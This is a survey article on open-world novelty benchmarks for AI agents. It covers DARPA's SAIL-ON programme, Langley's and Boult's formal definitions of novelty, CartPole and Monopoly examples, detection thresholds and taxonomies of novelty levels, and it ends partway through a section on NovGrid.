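# Open-world novelty benchmarks for AI agents: how novelties are defined, introduced mid-run and scored across domains

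## Open worlds, agents and the research programme behind the benchmarks

An open-world novelty benchmark tests how an artificial agent copes when its environment changes without warning. The agent starts under conditions that it already handles well. At some point the evaluators change those conditions and continue scoring to see whether the agent notices and whether its performance recovers. Most such tests use simulators or games such as Monopoly, because experimenters can change their rules but can't change how the physical world behaves.

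An *open world*, in this literature, is a setting in which an agent can meet things and rules that its designers did not provide for. Chess under its ordinary rules is a closed world. Ted Senator, a programme manager at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), explained in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) that it could become an open one if, in the middle of a game, the board grew, rooks started to move like bishops, or the aim changed to capturing all the opponent's pawns. A chess program would then have to work out what had happened and play on. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* uses the phrase in a newer, separate sense, for trials of AI on long, messy real-world tasks such as building and shipping a product.

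### A vehicle in unfamiliar water

Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) gives an example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Engineers build an unmanned underwater vehicle to work near the surface along a coast, where it performs reliably. It then enters a different region without being told that conditions have changed. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and strong currents drag it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it runs into upward currents, and chemical reactions degrade its batteries.

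The *agent* is the software that takes in observations, such as sonar readings, and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as collecting objects from the water. The *environment* is everything else. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) include the agent's body, its sensors and the effects of its actions in the environment, and exclude only its decision-making. By this definition, a bent propeller and a new current are both changes in the environment.

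A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, such as steering right when the vehicle drifts left. Langley prefers the broader term *expertise*, which also includes the agent's knowledge of sonar, currents and propellers. The problem is the same whether engineers wrote that expertise by hand or a learning algorithm extracted it from data.

A *domain* is a game, simulator or other software environment together with its task. An *instance* is one problem within a domain, such as one mission for the vehicle or one game of Monopoly. A *trial* is a sequence of instances, with ordinary ones first and changed ones after. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, compares the agent being tested with a *baseline agent*, a state-of-the-art agent for the ordinary domain that may have no means of detecting a change or reacting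 to it. If the baseline agent's score falls sharply after the change, ordinary competence was not enough to handle it.

### Langley's problem

Langley sets the problem out as three things given and one to find:

- Given: an agent that uses expertise to operate in a range of settings.
- Given: expertise that is good enough for acceptable performance in those settings.
- Given: only a little experience of a world where "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance".
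- Find: the moments at which the world changed, and the revised expertise that will bring performance back to an acceptable level.

The third line is the most important because it rules out the obvious remedy of retraining the agent. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error from rewards, had produced impressive game players by 2019. Langley objects that it needs millions of repeated runs, which are impossible for a physical vehicle without a simulator. A small experiment by Balloch and colleagues illustrates how much retraining a simple change can require. They trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent for 500,000 steps in a tiny grid world where it had to fetch a key and open a door, and then changed which key worked. The agent could adapt only by continuing to train. It needed about 300,000 more steps to settle, and it settled at a lower reward than before.

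Starting afresh would also discard knowledge that still holds, since Langley points out that only some aspects of the environment will have changed. The agent may also have to start over again at the next change. Langley therefore emphasises revising expertise piece by piece, and faster than the environment changes. Langley also assumes that the changes are reasonably stable, because learning is worthwhile only if they last. A passing disturbance calls for a short-term adjustment instead.

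The definition is narrower than later work in two ways. Read literally, "degrade performance" excludes beneficial changes, which Balloch and colleagues include. For example, a locked door may become unlocked, and an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. The definition also sets a target of only "acceptable" performance, whereas Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning* that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that, like an immune system, it should get better at handling adverse events after going through them.

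Langley lists four abilities that the task appears to require. Suppose the vehicle keeps veering to the right.

- *Performing* is the ordinary work of perceiving, planning and steering with the expertise the agent already has.
- *Monitoring* compares what happens with what the agent expected, both in the surroundings and in its own behaviour. Here it registers the veering as an anomaly.
- *Diagnosing* produces possible causes and chooses among them. The trouble might be a cross current, or it might be a misaligned propeller.
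- *Repairing* revises the piece of expertise that the diagnosis blames. A cross current calls for a controller that allows for currents, a misaligned propeller for a new model of the propeller.

An agent that gets the third step wrong will repair something that was not broken. Researchers had studied each of these abilities for years, but Langley complained that nobody had combined them. Model-based diagnosis, for instance, finds the fault in a specific case but does not revise the general model. In research on metacognition, programs inspect traces of their own reasoning for gaps in knowledge. Langley thought that no single method would be enough, but that some combination of methods organised within one agent might be.

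### SAIL-ON

Langley's paper drew on Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme that DARPA had announced in February 2019. Work began that November, according to Baker's *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, an article from one of the participating institutes. The programme finished in 2023, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025). That paper is an insiders' history, since one of its four authors, Senator, managed the programme at its launch.

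The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), set out 42 months of work in three phases, the first lasting 18 months and the others 12 months each. It had three aims: to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterising novelty, to create AI systems that act appropriately in open worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains, one of them military. The motive was military. Makers of self-driving cars deal with surprises by retraining on enormous numbers of recorded miles, but Senator thought it impractical to collect similar data for ground vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory. An agent there would have to recognise and characterise a change in the world by itself, adapt its response, and then update its model of the world.

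SAIL-ON's division of labour set it apart as an experiment. Some teams built *novelty generators*, software that produces changed versions of a domain, and others built agents. An independent government team was to verify the results and run the military test at the end.

DARPA's reason was that, in existing research, the people who invented the novelties also developed the solutions. A designer who knows that the next test will add a third die to Monopoly can write an agent that counts dice. The agent will pass, but this doesn't show whether it can handle a change its designer didn't anticipate. Holder and colleagues argue that such experiments misrepresent what an agent can do and often lead to over-engineered applications that fail once deployed. They call the remedy a "firewall" between evaluators and agent designers.

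DARPA let an organisation bid to build both agents and generators if it explained how its own agent would gain no advantage against its own generator. It could, for example, block the flow of information between its two teams, or have its agent tested only in other teams' domains. This was partly for fairness, but DARPA also worried that a generator might subtly favour one approach to building agents without anyone noticing. For a similar reason, it preferred generators whose output was hard to predict to ones that picked from a long list of prepared situations. It also required every agent to face several domains, because it wanted general techniques rather than an agent that was very good only at a single game such as Monopoly.

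DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly simulator built for the programme and calls this kind of experiment "double-blind". The agents had to start reacting as soon as a novelty appeared, and could not go offline to retrain. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), one team describes a trial in which its agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three opponents that the evaluators had programmed. A novelty appeared during one of those games and remained in every later game.

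The firewall let some information through, as DARPA intended. The call for proposals had both groups of teams revise a shared list of novelty levels as the programme went on, so agent designers knew roughly what kinds of change to expect, but not which specific change would come. "Unanticipated" is best read in that narrower sense. Holder and colleagues concede that hiding the novelties and the schemes for generating them makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they still consider the secrecy essential.

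The programme grew harder, and by the end each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military one. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) set out to map the surprises of military operations onto the general scheme used in the laboratory experiments.

Some of the programme's results fit poorly with Langley's four abilities. Holder and colleagues found that how well an agent reacted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty. Some agents carried on because their approach did not rely on the details that had changed. Characterising the novelty, which is close to what Langley calls diagnosis, did not significantly improve adaptation either. A vehicle that corrects every drift, whatever the cause, can hold its course without knowing anything about its propellers. Monitoring and diagnosis may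 still be necessary for harder changes, but the results do not support treating them as necessary for every change.

Research on the problem has continued since SAIL-ON ended. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Langley's formulation and applies it to language-model agents that work at the command line, where the novelty may be a folder that has become read-only.

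### Neighbouring problems

Machine learning researchers had studied change under other names long before 2019, and the names are easy to confuse. Three features help distinguish novelty benchmarks: the change is unannounced, it lasts, and the agent is not retested on its old tasks afterwards. Pinto and colleagues do assume that agents know each trial contains a single change, but the agents still have to find out when it will come and what it will be.

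*Outlier detection* differs from open-world novelty in that the change does not last. An outlier is a stray observation, such as one garbled sonar echo, against a background that stays the same. It arrives unannounced, but the sensible response is to flag or discard it, and there are no old tasks to return to because they never went away. According to Balloch and colleagues, outlier methods assume a correct distribution and look for points outside it, while a novelty changes the distribution itself. An agent can't tell the two apart at first, because the first odd echo in new water looks exactly like an outlier and only further odd echoes can show that it was not one.

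*Concept drift*, a change over time in the process that generates a stream of data, is much harder to distinguish from novelty. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines the change as "unforeseeable", so it comes unannounced. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off deviations, so the change lasts. Neither definition requires a return to the old data. Drift and novelty are alike in all three respects. Pinto and colleagues note that work on data streams typically concerns classification, with several gradual changes in one stream and no separate trials. This difference is more a matter of convention than of principle, since *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) covers abrupt drift as well as gradual. Kejriwal and Thomas draw a better distinction, arguing that drift research deals with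 shifts in statistical distributions, whereas novelty in a game is structural and the agent has only a few discrete observations to go on. For example, a third die changes the structure of the game, and an agent may have to make sense of it within a few turns.

In *transfer learning*, a system reuses what it learned on one task to do better at another. The new task lasts, and the aim is to do well on it without returning to the old one. But somebody tells the system that the task has changed, so it doesn't have to detect the change, which is half of the problem. DARPA objected that transfer takes careful engineering before a system goes into use and does not happen during use. Balloch and colleagues add that the two tasks may have little to do with each other, while the worlds before and after a novelty are always related.

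*Continual learning* puts a system through a sequence of tasks, usually with known boundaries between them. Each task lasts until the next begins, and evaluators test the system on the current task and all the earlier ones. The underwater vehicle would have to return to its coast and show that it could still navigate there. A novelty trial never returns the agent to the original world. After the change, the agent's score depends only on the changed world, so an agent that forgot ordinary Monopoly as soon as the rules changed would lose no points. Holder and colleagues list such forgetting among the significant challenges for open-world AI, but the trials they describe do not penalize it.

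## What counts as a novelty

When DARPA launched SAIL-ON, it defined novel situations as ones that break "implicit or explicit assumptions" in an agent's model of the world, including other agents and how they interact (quoted in Kejriwal and Thomas). Kejriwal and Thomas call this definition good but very broad, and their Monopoly simulator shows why. On the US board, Boardwalk and Park Place form the blue group, and a player must own both before building on either. If evaluators recolour Boardwalk lime green, which no other property uses, each property becomes its own group, and a player who owns only Boardwalk can build there at once. If they recolour both properties lime green, the game hardly changes, and an agent that can't handle novelty can play on as long as its software doesn't crash on the unknown colour name.

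Under DARPA's definition, whether the double recolouring is a novelty depends on whether the agent ever assumed that those properties were blue. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) start from similar puzzles: a noticeable change that doesn't affect the task, a harmful change that the agent can't perceive, and a random sensor error in an unchanged world. They distinguish three senses of novelty. Something can be new in the world, in what reaches the agent, or according to the agent, and it can be new in one sense but not another.

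### The parts of the framework

The *world state*, *w*, is a list of numbers describing whatever matters to the task at one moment. For the underwater vehicle from the previous section, these would include the currents, the positions of rocks and the charge in the batteries.

The agent never has direct access to the world state, *w*. A *perceptual operator*, P, turns w into an *observation*, x = P(w), which usually contains fewer numbers than w. P includes the sonar, the cameras and any processing of their signals before they reach the agent's decision-making. Boult and colleagues count all of this as external to the agent.

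The agent has an internal *agent state*, *s*. A state recognition function, *f*, takes the latest observation and the current agent state, and returns a new agent state and an action. After the action, the world moves to its next state, possibly with some randomness. Some agent states may represent "this is novel", and the set of these states in the framework is *N*. For many programs *N* is empty, because their designers gave them no way to register novelty.

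The *record of experience*, E, contains every world state that the agent has been through, including any it has forgotten or never noticed. Only an "oracle", someone with full access to the truth, can consult it. In a benchmark, the evaluators come closest to that role.

A *dissimilarity function*, D, compares two world states and returns a non-negative number. D_world compares the full states, while D_obs compares only what comes through the perceptual operator. Both functions depend on the task, so two physically different states can have a dissimilarity of zero. Each function has a threshold, δ, and a difference counts as novel only when it exceeds that threshold.

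*Regret* is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. World regret judges the action against the best choice given the full, true state of the world, while observation regret judges it against the choice of the best agent with the same observations. If a vehicle hits a rock that its sonar could not have shown, world regret is high, but observation regret may be zero because no agent with that sonar would have done better. A third measure, agent regret, can be higher than observation regret when the agent chooses poorly.

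With these parts, Boult and colleagues state three conditions for a new world state, w′:

- *World novelty*: the smallest value of D_world(w, w′), over every w in E, is greater than δ_world.
- *Observation novelty*: the smallest value of D_obs(w, w′), over every w in E, is greater than δ_obs.
- *Agent novelty*: f sends the agent into a state in N, or cannot match the observation to any state the agent has.

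The first two conditions are hard to meet because they take the smallest value, so a single close precedent anywhere in the record makes w′ familiar. If the world state includes probabilities, a change in them can qualify without any new object. A loaded die could therefore be a world novelty in Monopoly even though it looks like any other die.

Agent novelty depends only on what the agent's software does, not on what is true outside the agent. If the vehicle meets unfamiliar kelp and classifies it as rope, there is no agent novelty, even though the classification is wrong.

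### The combined types

Each of the three conditions can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations. Boult and colleagues name the useful ones and add two types based on regret. Most of the examples below come from CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty all hold | A steady sideways force starts to act on the cart, the pole moves differently, and the agent declares a change |
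| Ignored | World or observation novelty holds, agent novelty does not | The same force acts, and the agent declares nothing |
| Imperceptible | World novelty holds, observation novelty does not | A second cart and pole, which the agent cannot observe and which touch nothing, get a longer pole |
| Faux | World novelty does not hold, but observation or agent novelty does | A transmission error garbles the picture of a scene that has not changed |
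| Managed | World novelty holds and regret stays minimal | The agent's pushes become somewhat stronger, and it balances the pole as well as before |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret disagree significantly | The cart changes colour, the agent receives no colour information, and the test penalises it for missing the change |

The types overlap. For example, stronger pushes are a unanimous managed novelty if the agent reports them and an ignored managed novelty if it doesn't. The names "ignored" and "managed" can also mislead, because they suggest failure and success. An agent may be right to ignore a faux novelty, and it can manage a novelty without doing anything about it.

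The three basic conditions also apply to tasks without a moving world. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), a world novelty may be an unfamiliar character, writer or background, and the agent's "state" is just the label it assigns to the writing. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024), a book by SAIL-ON's working group on novelty, collects further applications to images, text and Monopoly. Each application needs its own dissimilarity and regret functions. The domains therefore share a template for definitions, but their dissimilarity values are not directly comparable.

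### CartPole worked through

CartPole is small enough to fill in every slot of the template. The agent pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds. It fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. Boult and colleagues describe the ordinary world with these values, among others:

| Quantity | Ordinary value | In the observation? |
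|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 | No |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 | No |
| Mass of the pole per unit of length | 0.1 | No |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 | No |
| Force of the agent's push | 10 | No |
| Sideways force on the cart | 0 | No |
| Position and velocity of the cart | Start at random between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |
| Angle and angular velocity of the pole | Start at random between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |

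The obvious way to measure dissimilarity is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. Boult and colleagues reject it, since the result would depend on the choice of units and two games in the same world would look different merely because the pole started at a different angle. They compare how two worlds unfold instead:

1. Take the old world, w, and the changed world, w′, and an agent that plays optimally in w.
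2. Let this agent play in w′, and note each observation x that it meets there and each action a that it takes.
3. Set the observable part of both worlds to x, and leave the hidden quantities, such as gravity, as they were.
4. Apply a in both worlds, let each run for one step, and square the difference between the two observations that result.
5. Average over the whole run and over different starting positions.

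In symbols, with T for the step that moves a world forward and M(w, x) for world w with its observable part set to x:

D_obs(w, w′) = average of [P(T(M(w, x), a)) − P(T(M(w′, x), a))]²

The result is the prediction error of an agent that acts in the new world but predicts as if it were still in the old one. Comparing two games in the same world gives a score of zero, wherever the pole starts. The measure isn't symmetric, because swapping w and w′ changes both the agent and the run. A change in gravity can be an observation novelty even though gravity isn't one of the four numbers the agent receives, because it alters how those numbers change over time.

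Boult and colleagues built a nearly optimal agent that never adapts. At each step it simulates both pushes using the ordinary values and chooses the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. It weights the pole's angle at 1 and its angular velocity at 0.005, and ignores the cart's position and speed. They then tested such agents in worlds where the simulation was wrong.

Within reasonable limits, changes to gravity, pole length or push force did not affect performance. This surprised Boult and colleagues because the agent was predicting with false values throughout. Performance changed only at the extremes, where a very weak push could not counter gravity and a very strong one immediately threw the pole past its limit. A sideways force did lower performance, and stronger forces lowered it more.

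The agent can only push left or right, so a false model does harm only when it leads the agent to pick the wrong side. If the push drops from 10 to 8, the two options change from +10 and −10 to +8 and −8, and the side that was better before usually still is. With the original push of 10, a sideways force of 3 to the right makes the options +13 and −7, and an agent whose model treats them as equally strong will sometimes push the wrong way. With a sideways force of 12, the options become +22 and +2. Both move the cart to the right, so the pole is bound to fall whatever the agent does.

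A novelty can test adaptation only if it lowers the score of the agent's old behaviour and a better behaviour exists. In CartPole, a moderate change in gravity can test only detection, because an agent that never adapts keeps its full score. A sideways force above 10 can't test adaptation either, because every agent fails.

Regret helps to identify novelties that call for adaptation. Boult and colleagues suggest running the optimal agent for the old world in the new one. If its regret is zero, it has nothing to gain by adapting. If its regret is positive, it could improve by updating its model. A drop in score is a worse guide. For example, when a sideways force exceeds the agent's push, the score collapses, but even the best available action leads to a fall, so little of the loss counts as regret. Singh and colleagues found that arbitrary changes to command-line tasks could likewise require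 no adaptation or make success impossible, so they define a novelty as a broken assumption in a strategy that had succeeded.

The result covers only one task with two possible actions, and a poorly trained agent might well perform worse after a change in gravity that doesn't affect an optimal one. When no optimal agent is available, Boult and colleagues allow any reference agent, but then the measured dissimilarity depends on which agent the evaluators choose.

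### Where the thresholds come from

The framework does not specify values for its thresholds, and later work by some of the same researchers treats this as a serious gap. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) write that the 2021 model was not operational, ignored random variation and gave no advice on setting δ. They add that comparing each new state with every earlier one would take too much computation.

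They worked on a three-dimensional CartPole with balls flying about the arena, and gave the agent a dissimilarity threshold of its own. The agent first played 3,000 ordinary games and recorded 64 measurements, such as the speed of the balls and the error in its own predictions. For each measurement, the researchers fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the 100 most extreme results. The curve gives the probability that a new value is too extreme for the ordinary world. A required probability p, such as 0.99, then translates into a threshold:

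δ = μ + σ(−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ)

Here μ, σ and ξ are the location, scale and shape of the fitted curve. A version of the agent that assumed bell-shaped data raised false alarms in roughly a quarter of the trials in which the novelty concerned the balls or their behaviour, while the Weibull version raised none. So whether an agent registers the same change as an agent novelty can depend on its statistical assumption about the ordinary world.

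Boult, Windesheim and colleagues also gave a computable definition of "nuisance". An agent is robust to a change if its regret stays within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's regret in the ordinary world. The change is a nuisance if the agent is robust to it but world regret moves by more than two standard deviations. This can happen because world regret in their experiments took into account both how long the pole stayed up and the evaluators' knowledge of whether a novelty was present.

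Two of their four groups of novelties, changes in relations and changes in interactions, proved to be nuisances. The agent was robust in 98 to 99% of these trials and detected the change in 3% or fewer. In the other two groups it detected every change. If a benchmark averaged detection over all four groups, the agent's score would be much lower because it missed changes that made no difference to its task. It is debatable whether the agent deserves that penalty. A change that is harmless now may matter when the task changes, and Boult, Windesheim and colleagues conclude that it can be useful to monitor things that seem irrelevant. But evaluators should know which of their novelties are nuisances before they interpret the score.

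In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues define a nuisance differently, as a novelty that neither blocks the agent's task nor offers a more efficient way of doing it. Their definition does not refer to two kinds of regret, and Boult and colleagues would call most of these nuisances managed novelties.

### Three hard cases

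Whether the double recolouring in Monopoly counts as a novelty under the framework depends on how the dissimilarity function D_world is defined. The function can legitimately compare the names of the colours, which makes the new board a world novelty, though a managed one. It can also legitimately compare which properties belong together, in which case the dissimilarity is zero and nothing novel has happened.

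*RAPid-Learn* (2022), by contrast, requires that a novelty stop the execution of the agent's plan, which excludes the double recolouring. But this seems to exclude the single recolouring too. A player who waits to own both Boardwalk and Park Place can still build on them, so the old plan works, and the agent only misses the chance to build sooner. Kejriwal and Thomas expect any agent to take that chance if it understands Monopoly well enough. A definition based only on failure would remove such opportunities from the test.

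In one version of the hidden-pole example, an extra cart and pole stand out of sight and touch nothing. If that pole gets longer, D_world is positive and D_obs is zero, so the change is imperceptible to any agent. It is also managed, because it doesn't hurt the agent's performance. If the evaluators award points for detecting it anyway, it becomes an imperceptible nuisance, and agents can earn those points only by luck.

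In the other version, an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. The agent still can't see the pendulum, but it can see the pole jerk. By the CartPole measure, the observations now develop differently, so this is an observation novelty. An oracle that sees the pendulum coming could move the cart in time, but the best agent limited to the four observed numbers may not be able to. World regret can then be high while observation regret is low, which makes the pendulum a nuisance in the 2021 sense even though it does real damage. The term is a warning about the score and does not mean that the change is trivial.

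Two versions of the framework treat the sensor glitch differently. In the 2020 preprint, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues let the perceptual operator change over time. When a glitch garbles a familiar scene, the world state is unchanged and only the observation is new, so the novelty is faux. The 2021 conference paper includes the sensor settings in the world state *w*. A faulty sensor then changes *w*, and the glitch can be a genuine world novelty if D_world gives those settings any weight. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* agrees with the 2021 version and lists sensor changes among its world novelties. The definition that Balloch and colleagues use also fits this version, because it places the agent's sensors in its environment.

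For a benchmark, the second reading is more practical when the fault lasts. A vehicle whose sonar has permanently lost half its range has to adapt just as it would to murky water, and evaluators can introduce either change deliberately. The first reading makes more sense for a single garbled echo, since an agent that reports a novelty after every brief sensor error will raise false alarms.

### Novel to whom

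In Boult's framework, each agent has its own record of experience, so the same change can be novel to one agent and familiar to another. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) goes further and makes novelty depend on what the agent can remember and work out for itself. An object the agent has met and forgotten is novel again, and one it has never met is not novel if the agent could have derived the idea of it from what it already knows.

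The two accounts disagree about an agent that forgets an object it has seen. Boult and colleagues keep the record outside the agent, so the forgotten object is not a world novelty, and if the agent flags it as new, it is a faux novelty. Muhammad and colleagues would call the object novel for as long as the agent fails to form a memory of it, whatever an onlooker expects. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) also treats novelty as specific to the agent, and distinguishes it from surprise, which occurs when something happens that is improbable in its context. For example, a Monopoly player would be surprised to roll five double sixes in a row, though nothing about the rolls is new.

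In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) object that defining novelty relative to an agent makes comparison impossible. Under such a definition, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences, which is never true of agents built by different teams. They therefore define a novelty as the difference between two environments, without reference to any agent or to when the change occurs.

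An environment-based definition is useful for ranking agents, because evaluators have to give every agent the same change and so need to describe it without referring to any agent. To interpret the ranking, they also need an agent-based definition, which takes into account whether the change was new to each agent. An agent that had trained with three dice, for example, would do well on a three-dice novelty without having to adapt.

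### Can anyone generate an open world?

Evaluators also have to produce novelties, and Boult and colleagues disagree with Langley about this step. Langley wants a theory of novelty to include explicit transformations, which are operations that turn the description of one environment into that of another, for instance by adding a kind of object or reversing a current. A full theory would include a formal language for stating these transformations, though Langley doesn't supply one. Researchers could use such a language to introduce changes systematically and test hypotheses about which kinds are hardest to recover from.

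Boult and colleagues reply that any theory of this kind must be incomplete. If a theory specifies some worlds, some states and a set of transformations that one could in principle list, it fixes in advance everything that can happen under it. A world whose possibilities are all fixed in advance is closed by definition, so a truly unforeseen change would fall outside the theory.

Boult and colleagues prefer what they call *implicit* theories. An equation f(x, y) = 0 defines a shape by giving a test for whether a point lies on it, even if nobody has a procedure for drawing the shape. Similarly, dissimilarity functions and thresholds provide a test for whether a state is novel, without specifying where the state came from. A generative model can be consistent with their definitions, but they don't require one.

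Molineaux and colleagues later built the kind of language Langley had asked for. It defines 30 operations on an environment's rules, such as adding an action, removing a precondition or changing the probability of an event, and further operations on the process that sets up each new game. One of their CartPole examples adds an effect to the push action, so that every push uses up part of a limited budget of force. Operations can be combined in sequences of any length, so the language can generate infinitely many novelties without an expert having to devise each one.

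The objection holds even though the language can produce infinitely many novelties. Each one is a sequence of the same operations, so they can all be listed in order, as the whole numbers can, and the world is still closed by Boult's standard.

The implicit approach has the advantage that it can be applied to states nobody thought to generate, but it can detect novelty only in the dimensions included in the world state. Somebody must choose those dimensions and decide how the dissimilarity function weighs them, a limit that Boult and colleagues don't address when they make the argument. If the world state for CartPole has no entry for colour, changing the cart from green to red produces a dissimilarity of zero, and the test detects no novelty.

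A test needs to be open-world only from the agent's point of view, so it can qualify even if its developers could list every object in it. Muhammad and colleagues, for example, call their testbed Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft, an open-world environment because the agent does not know in advance what objects it might see.

The reply seems right about what a benchmark needs, and in practice Boult's group works in much the same way. The three-dimensional CartPole simulator has a finite list of roughly 200 properties that evaluators can change. One team chose the changes and hid them from the team that designed the agent. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues still call Langley's framework "formally closed", but add that their own expanded model can use it. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, presents the definitions from SAIL-ON, Langley and Boult side by side, then builds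 its novelties from SAIL-ON's categories.

Openness to the agent, though, lasts only as long as the agent's designers don't know what is coming. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to anticipate novelties to some extent, because an agent needs an initial set of categories, and they describe what an agent can represent as a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. If the designers' categories match the generator's, the agent may do well on changes it has never met and still be unable to represent a change of another kind. Hiding the individual novelties does not remove this problem. Only novelties from outside the shared categories would expose it, and Boult and colleagues expect any fixed generator to miss those.

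## Types of novelty

The categories that SAIL-ON's evaluators and agent designers shared are one of several schemes for sorting novelties. Langley's transformations and SAIL-ON's levels both sort them by which part of the world changes. Balloch and colleagues, who built the grid world NovGrid, also consider whether the change concerns one thing or a relation between things, and whether it makes the task longer or shorter. Pinto and colleagues sort novelties only by the score an agent could still reach. Because the schemes use different criteria, two novelties can share a label in one scheme and differ widely in another.

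### What changes

Langley describes an environment as a space, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints that all of them obey. A novelty transforms one of these four parts:

- *Spatio-temporal transformations* alter the space or the conditions that vary across it. A current might reverse, or water that was equally viscous everywhere might become thicker in some places.
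- *Structural transformations* alter the things in the world. They add or remove kinds of object, give existing kinds new attributes, or shift the usual values of those attributes. Langley counts the contents of agents' minds as structures too, so a change in whom another agent takes for an ally belongs here.
- *Process transformations* alter how things behave over time. Hailstorms begin, a vehicle turns more slowly, or its sensors develop a blind spot.
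- *Constraint transformations* alter the conditions under which processes apply, such as the temperature a reaction needs. They also cover agents' goals and social norms, such as the rules of a race.

These four types overlap. Pinto and colleagues classify a changed picture of the Angry Birds game as a spatio-temporal transformation because it alters what the agent sees. Langley, however, associates changes of representation with mental structures and classifies new perceptual mechanisms as processes. The same changed picture could therefore fit three of the four types.

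SAIL-ON began with nine varieties of novelty, which Langley lists from DARPA's presentation to prospective bidders: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Kejriwal and Thomas illustrate the first three. In Monopoly, a new type of building beyond houses and hotels is a class novelty, and the recoloured Boardwalk is an attribute novelty. Turning the Angry Birds screen upside down is a representation novelty because it changes how the game's contents are specified. Kejriwal and Thomas also call a loaded die a class novelty, but admit that it may not belong to an unseen class.

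That list mixed what has changed ("relations" and "goals") with the form the change takes ("classes" and "attributes"). By January 2022, the programme's novelty working group had separated the two. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting eight levels, and every definition begins "New classes, attributes, or representations of". The first three varieties on the old list had become forms that a novelty at any level could take. The new list kept relations, interactions and goals, added agents, actions and events, and dropped capabilities and context as headings. Some versions changed "environment" to "rules", while others kept it.

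The examples below come from *NovPhy*, which uses Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The ordinary version already contains "Air Turbulence", a device that pushes passing objects upwards, which *NovPhy* classifies as an agent.

| Level | What is new | Phase | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no will of their own | 1 | A pig or block of an unfamiliar colour |
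| 2. Agents | Things that do have a will | 2 | A fan that blows objects to the right |
| 3. Actions | The behaviour of other agents | 2 | Air Turbulence pushes upwards harder |
| 4. Relations | Static properties of the relationships between several things | 2 | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
| 5. Interactions | Dynamic properties of behaviour that affects several things | 2 | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract other kinds |
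| 6. Rules | Constraints that affect everything | 3 | Gravity pulls upwards |
| 7. Goals | The objectives of other agents | 3 | Air Turbulence tries to push objects down instead of up |
| 8. Events | Series of state changes that no agent directly brings about | 3 | A storm starts once the first bird has died |

The phases are those of the SAIL-ON programme, as Chadwick and colleagues describe them. Levels 1 to 3 concern single entities, levels 4 and 5 concern several at once, and levels 6 to 8 are "complex phenomena". The teams graded difficulty separately as easy, medium or hard, since the level numbers do not rank it. According to Molineaux and colleagues, the levels are still called a "hierarchy" only for historical reasons.

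No level is named for a change in what the tested agent's own actions do, because level 3 is about *other* agents. The older list had "capabilities", which Langley matched to the effects of agents' actions, including the tested agent's. Under the newer list, evaluators would probably have to classify a weaker push in CartPole as a change in interactions or rules.

Sources differ on whether a novelty can change the tested agent's own goal. Chadwick and colleagues keep the goal fixed because they argue that changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The January 2022 guidance, which Molineaux and colleagues reproduce, allows such a change if the domain already has a teammate who gives the agent new instructions.

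### How the change is expressed

NovGrid distinguishes changes to objects from changes to the agent's own actions. In an *object novelty*, something the agent doesn't control, such as a key, a door or a pool of lava, appears, disappears or changes. An *action novelty* changes when an action is possible or what it does. For example, the agent may have to issue the command to pick something up twice before it works.

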